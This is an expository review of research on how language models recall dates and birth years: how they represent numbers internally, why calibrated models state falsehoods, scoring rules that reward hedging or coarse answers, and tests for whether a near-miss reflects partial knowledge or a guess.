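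In a test on GPT-J, patching in the formula's approximation of the hidden state during addition problems raised the correct answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real hidden state. The circles alone raised it by 6.8, so addition depended on them much more than on the straight scale. Models may use similar circles for some calculations with dates. *a geometric calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, describes a model that works out months by adding positions on circles of 2, 5 and 10.

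For other questions about dates, a model's internal scale for years seems to matter more than the separate digits. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on tasks such as adding days to a date. In widely used languages, splitting years into single digits did little harm, and models did better when a linear probe could read years accurately from their hidden states. In less common languages and calendars, how the tokeniser split dates mattered more. But the dates were in the prompt, so the study does not show whether a model uses the scale or the digits for a year it has to recall.

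If a model recalled years by combining a rough scale with an exact last digit, its errors would be multiples of ten years. Suppose its estimate of the scale has a typical error of 15 years, and for someone born in 1967 it gives the year ending in 7 that is closest to that estimate. It would be right 26 percent of the time and off by exactly ten years 42 percent of the time, which the ten-year test would easily detect. A smooth distribution of errors would instead suggest that when a model fails to recall the exact year, it also fails to recall the last digit.

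## Partial knowledge or an informed guess

A near miss, such as answering 1904 when the correct year is 1902, can come from partial knowledge or from a sensible guess. Statistical theory explains why models guess, but it treats all wrong answers alike. Studies that collect several answers to the same question, or ask for a range instead of a single number, come closer to measuring partial knowledge.

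### Why models state false dates

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model trained to predict text well will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what they ate last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from rules the way it can work out that 572 is smaller than 120,523.

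The proof depends on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model gives match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. A forecaster who gave the annual average chance of rain every day would also be calibrated, so calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Training a model to predict text tends to make it calibrated, because correcting miscalibrated probabilities would improve its predictions.

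Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about 200 of the next 1,000 such statements in similar text will be about people whose birthdays have not appeared before. A calibrated model must make statements about unseen birthdays about as often as real text does. It has no information about those birthdays, so about 364 in 365 of these statements will be false, and its error rate on birthdays should be close to 20 percent.

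Kalai and colleagues call this share of one-off facts the singleton rate. They extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays E is 364, so the second term is about 0.005. With ten billion examples, the third is about 0.002.

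The result applies to models that have only learned to predict text. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. Chat training can also reduce errors while making a model somewhat less well calibrated.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. In simple models that predict each word from the one before, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 percent as the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 percent. Small T5 and GPT-2 language models trained on invented biographies also made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once.

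The theory also implies that making a model less calibrated could reduce its errors. Repeating 5 percent of the training examples ten times near the end of training made the smallest T5 model less calibrated and cut its false statements by about 40 percent. In GPT-2, repeating examples late led to more false statements, while repeating them early cut false statements by 8 to 10 percent.

Under this theory, 1904 is as wrong as 1957 for someone born in 1902. The theory also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely to be correct. That is reasonable for the day of the year, but a person's colleagues, jobs and books narrow down their birth year even if no text states it. If these clues leave 50 equally likely years, the theory predicts that 98 percent of guesses will be wrong, but not whether they will miss by 2 years or 20. If the clues leave only five, the second term in the formula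 grows to 0.5, and the formula guarantees errors only if more than half of the facts are one-offs.

### How far off a guess should be

Suppose two calibrated models must give a philosopher's birth year. One assigns the years from 1902 to 1906 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The other assigns equal probability to every year from 1901 to 1950.

| | Five likely years | Fifty equally likely years |
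|---|---|---|
| Best single answer | 1904 | 1925 |
| Exactly right | 40% | 2% |
| Within one year | 80% | 6% |
| Average error | 0.8 years | 12.5 years |

For the second model, 1925 is the best answer only for keeping the average error small. Every year is equally likely to be exactly right, so it could just as well answer 1904. If the philosopher was born in 1902, both models could make the same near miss by answering 1904, the first from fairly precise information and the second by luck. Their errors would look very different over a few hundred people.

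Exact-match scoring gives one point for the correct year and zero for any other answer, so both models do better on average by naming a year. The first model's expected score is 0.40 and the second's is 0.02, while "I don't know" and "some time in the 1900s" score zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such scoring, declining to answer is never the best strategy, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

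They propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the first model can expect −0.20 points for its best year and the second −0.96, and both should say "I don't know". The penalty therefore prevents the first model's partial knowledge from being reported as well as the second model's guess.

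Giving credit for correct but less detailed answers avoids this problem. Ellinger and Groh score a correct date by how much it narrows down a period of 1,000 years:

score = log(1000 ÷ width in years) ÷ log(1000 × 365)

A correct day scores 1, a correct year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. In the example, the two models could expect these scores:

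| Answer | Five likely years | Fifty equally likely years |
|---|---|---|
| A year | −0.38 | −0.97 |
| A decade | 0.36 | −0.73 |
| The twentieth century | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

The first model does best by naming the decade, and the second by naming the century. Naming a year would be the wrong choice for both even if there were no penalty for errors, because the expected score would then be only 0.22 points for the first model and 0.01 for the second.

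More recent models also guess when they should not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some tests they told the models that declining to answer would earn 75 or 90 percent of the credit for a correct answer, equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong one. With those penalties, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

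The researchers also had each model answer twice and decline if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44 to 14 percent of the total, but correct answers also fell, from 49 to 42 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. Such a check could discard partial knowledge about dates. A model that answers 1903 and then 1904 might decline, even though both answers place the event in nearly the same period.

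### What repeated answers have in common

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, were the first to test systematically whether detailed wrong answers contain correct but less detailed information. They asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born, and its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so all three answers had the right year but the wrong day and month.

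Their method collects several answers and asks a language model what they have in common, allowing it to answer "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful. For Bils, the result should be 1958. By contrast, when Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, and the three answers have nothing useful in common.

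Yona and colleagues tested the method on about 12,000 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, for example, they accepted Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex or England. Accepting less detailed answers raised the accuracy of the ordinary answers from Google's PaLM 2 models by only about 5 percentage points, because the models nearly always gave detailed ones. It raised the accuracy of the combined answers by nearly 20 points. In the medium-sized model, combining answers cut errors from 50 percent to between 35 and 37 percent, and the model said "I don't know" to only 7 percent of questions.

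For obscure people and things, accuracy fell steeply when only fully detailed answers counted, but levelled off when less detailed answers counted too. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that models have coarse knowledge about rare subjects rather than none. But they acknowledge that coarse answers are easier to guess. A model could guess that someone with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia and often be right, which would produce the same levelling off. The 20-point gain is also weak evidence about years, because most of the answers were names of people, places and organisations.

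Ellinger and Groh applied a similar idea to dates of birth and death. They collected 20 answers to each question and found the most detailed date on which at least 16 agreed. They then trained the model to give that date in a single answer, or to say "I don't know" if too few answers agreed. The table shows average scores on the scale described above. It also includes the scores from cutting all of a model's answers to the single level of detail that worked best for that model.

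| Model | Ordinary answers | Best single level | Trained to choose the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The best single level was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others. Ministral's ordinary answers were correct 38 percent of the time, about half as often as the same answers cut to the year, so many of its wrong dates had the right year.

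If a model knew everyone's dates equally well, choosing the level separately for each person could not beat a good fixed level. Ministral and Qwen beat it, which suggests that the agreement among their answers reflects how well they know each date. LFM2.5 gained almost nothing, and Gemma did worse. The training may have changed how often the models declined to answer, so the gains may not come entirely from choosing the right level.

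For other kinds of questions, the researchers also compared the models' answers with generic ones such as "an author". They ranked any correct answer, however vague, above a wrong one. Against every model, with or without the training, the generic answers won more often than they lost. A test that gives credit for vague answers therefore needs a check on how well a model could score by being vague about everything.

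Decades and centuries are also awkward categories for measuring agreement. The answers 1969, 1970 and 1971 fall within two years of each other, but the most detailed category they share is the twentieth century. Measuring the spread of the answers in years would avoid this. With either measure, though, agreement shows only which answers a model tends to produce, since a model that has memorised a wrong date can repeat it 20 times.

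### Asking for a range

A model could also report partial knowledge by giving a range. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 400 statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the correct values from survey and other data, and the exact figures did not appear in published sources, so a close answer was more likely to be an estimate than a recalled figure.

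The best models were fairly accurate, with median errors of 16 to 21 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and about 23 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also asked for ranges with a 95 percent chance of containing the correct value, but these were far too narrow. Only 9 to 44 percent of them contained it, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. More reasoning made the ranges wider overall but didn't significantly improve how often they contained the correct value.

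The models' estimates were not always much better than a crude guess. On questions about percentages in a US health survey, they were closer to the correct value than a fixed answer of 50 percent only 61 percent of the time. Their median estimate was 18 percent, compared with a median correct value of 40 percent. Hobor and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on low figures when they are unsure about health statistics, which would be a poor guess based on the type of question.

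Ranges that are too narrow can be widened afterwards. The researchers used 30 percent of the questions to measure how large the errors usually were relative to the widths of the ranges, then widened the ranges for the remaining questions accordingly. In most cases, close to 95 percent of the new ranges contained the correct value. This corrects how often the ranges contain the right value on average, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to distinguish its better estimates from its worse ones.

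A model's probabilities for its answers may reflect some of the missing uncertainty. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models for rough orders of magnitude, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. When asked for ranges with 90 and 99 percent certainty, GPT-4o-mini gave ranges that contained the correct value 63 and 64 percent of the time, respectively. Ranges built from its token probabilities contained the correct value 85 and 90 percent of the time.

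Epstein and colleagues propose that the range a model gives leaves out the extremes of its own distribution of possible values. That would explain why asking for more certainty made almost no difference. If the same applies to birth years, a model's distribution could reflect the uncertainty of a date reasonably well while the range it states is still too narrow. But their questions mostly require calculation, and they had the necessary probabilities for only one of the commercial models.

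*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared six leading models' estimates with actual data. The estimates contained some information, but only about as much as five samples drawn from that data. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a narrow range from a model is poor evidence that its estimate is accurate.

### What would show graded knowledge

If a model has graded knowledge of a date, its answers should be closer to the true date than a group guess, stay close together when the question is reworded, and spread out more when the model is further from the truth. Each of these patterns can be absent for a different reason, and a guess can produce some of them.

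Comparing the model's answers with a group guess, for instance through a skill score, matters most because it can show that the model has information the guesser lacks.

Rewording a question shows whether the answer depends on accidental features of the question. "When was Popper born?" and "What is Popper's year of birth?" should produce similar years, whereas a random choice from a wide range would usually change between wordings. But a stable answer can still be a group guess, as Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) show in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* They gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models reworded questions about invented names, so the models could not have learned anything about the subjects. For Llama 2 7B, they still collected 8,414 prompts for which the model's answer recurred across at least five wordings.

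The third criterion requires repeated answers to many questions. For each person, researchers would measure how widely the model's answers vary and how far they are from the true year on average, and check whether the errors are larger when the answers vary more. If the model's uncertainty followed a bell curve and was well calibrated, the average error of its central answer would be about 0.8 times the standard deviation. A model that repeats a memorised wrong date would fail this test, because its answers would be wrong without varying.

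A model can be calibrated without meeting this criterion. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

Researchers usually measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the studies one paper reviews, this chance was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than random. In the paper's simulation, where the chance was 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the correct answers. The studies of exact answers leave open whether confidence can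 also separate an error of 2 years from one of 20.

A guess based only on someone's group can also pass the third test. If a model has learned only that someone was a silent-film actor, its answers may vary little and be fairly accurate, because most such actors were born within a few decades. Its answers may vary much more and be much less accurate for someone it can identify only as a philosopher. The test is more informative when it compares people from the same group.

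### Asking about people who do not exist

Questions about invented people can show what a model guesses when it has no information about the individual. For each real person, researchers would invent several people with similar names and the same occupation and nationality, ask the model for their birth years in the same words, and compare the answers with the real person's birth year. This gives a better baseline than the average birth year in a database because it measures what the model itself guesses for that group.

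The questions should come in two forms, one with only a name and one that adds "the Austrian philosopher" or a similar description. Suppose the answers for invented people miss the real person's birth year by 30 years on average when the question gives only a name, and by 12 years when it adds the description. The average error for the real people would then depend on what the model knows about them, as in these made-up figures:

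| What the model knows about the real person | Name only | Name and description |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 years | 12 years |
| Only occupation and nationality | 12 years | 12 years |
| Something more about the person's dates | 4 years | 4 years |

The last row would be good evidence that a model has information beyond the named groups, but its answers could still be based on a narrower group. It might have learned that a philosopher belonged to a certain circle in Vienna and guessed from the ages of the other members. Researchers could add that circle to the description too, but they can't list every group.

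The invented names also have to suggest the same period as the real ones, because first names go in and out of fashion, and the researchers have to check that no notable person has those names. Newer models may decline to answer questions about people they do not recognise. Instructing the model to give a best guess on every question would reduce these refusals, but it may also change how the model answers about real people.

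Saynova and colleagues showed that this kind of control matters. They examined 1,209 correct answers that earlier research had treated as factual recall, and judged that 510 probably relied on shortcuts such as the nationality a name suggests. Another 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

The researchers also found that exact recall depended most on feed-forward parts of the middle layers at the position of the name, while guesses and shortcuts depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt. If the same difference appeared for dates, it could help identify guesses from the model's internal activity. But their questions were about topics like places, and neither this comparison nor the one with invented people seems to have been published for birth years.

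### Whether an inference from the group counts as knowledge

Suppose a model has never learned Popper's birth year but infers 1904 from remembering that he was a twentieth-century philosopher from Vienna. One view is that it knows roughly when he was born, because it had to recall several facts about him and the date follows from them. A historian who dates an unsigned letter by its paper and handwriting also reasons from what is typical of a group, and few people would call the result a mere guess. On this view, the only requirements are that the reasoning is reliable and the answer is no more precise than the evidence allows.

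The opposing view is that the model knows about Viennese philosophers and has applied this to Popper without knowing anything about his birth. It would give the same answer for any philosopher described the same way, including an invented one. Saynova and colleagues note that most scholars don't count guesswork as knowledge, and they separate exact recall from shortcuts for a similar reason. A model that says Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because her name sounds Swedish is right, but it would say the same of a woman with a similar name who was born in Finland.

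The two views are easier to reconcile if one asks where the model got its information about the group. The model can infer little about Popper from a name that sounds Austrian, and the question itself may supply his occupation. But if the model recalls his occupation and city from the name alone, it has some knowledge of him. Comparing its answers to the two forms of the question in the control above would measure this difference. Even static vectors contain information about individuals in this weaker sense, since they can be used to place many people in roughly the right century.

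Popper's profession and city may justify the answer "the early twentieth century", but they cannot justify choosing 1904 over 1903. Graded knowledge requires information that narrows the value for the particular person. An answer that the model would give for anyone with the same profession and city should therefore not count as graded knowledge, even if the model remembered those two facts about Popper.

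### Whether an exact year misleads

The two models in the earlier example could both answer 1904 without qualification, one with a 40 percent chance of being right and the other with a 2 percent chance. A reader could not tell which was which. This is the main reason to think an unhedged year misleads even when it reflects rough knowledge of the date. Yona and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with unwarranted confidence. By that definition, "probably around 1904" would be an error but not a hallucination if the true year was 1902.

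Some researchers argue that a model's wording should reflect how likely it is to give the same answer again. This is easier than knowing whether the answer is true, since it depends only on the model. But it would not help with a date the model has memorised wrongly, because the model would state the wrong date consistently and confidently.

Giving an exact year may still be reasonable, because someone who asks for a year usually wants one. If the model is within two years on most questions, its best guess may be more useful than a decade. An error of two years does little harm in a casual conversation about Popper but could matter a great deal in a legal document. Kalai and colleagues also say that how serious an error is depends on the context, and they consider a guess appropriate if the person has asked for one. However, few people say how sure they want the model to be.

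Hedging also has to be informative. A model that put "probably" in front of every date would be no more helpful than one that never did. Ellinger and Groh point out that the word does not show which part of a date is uncertain. In "probably March 10, 1879", it could be the day, the month or the year. "In 1879" or "around 1879" is clearer. A precise range such as "between 1902 and 1906" is clearer still, but it could mislead a reader more than "around 1904" would, because models' stated ranges rarely contain the correct value.
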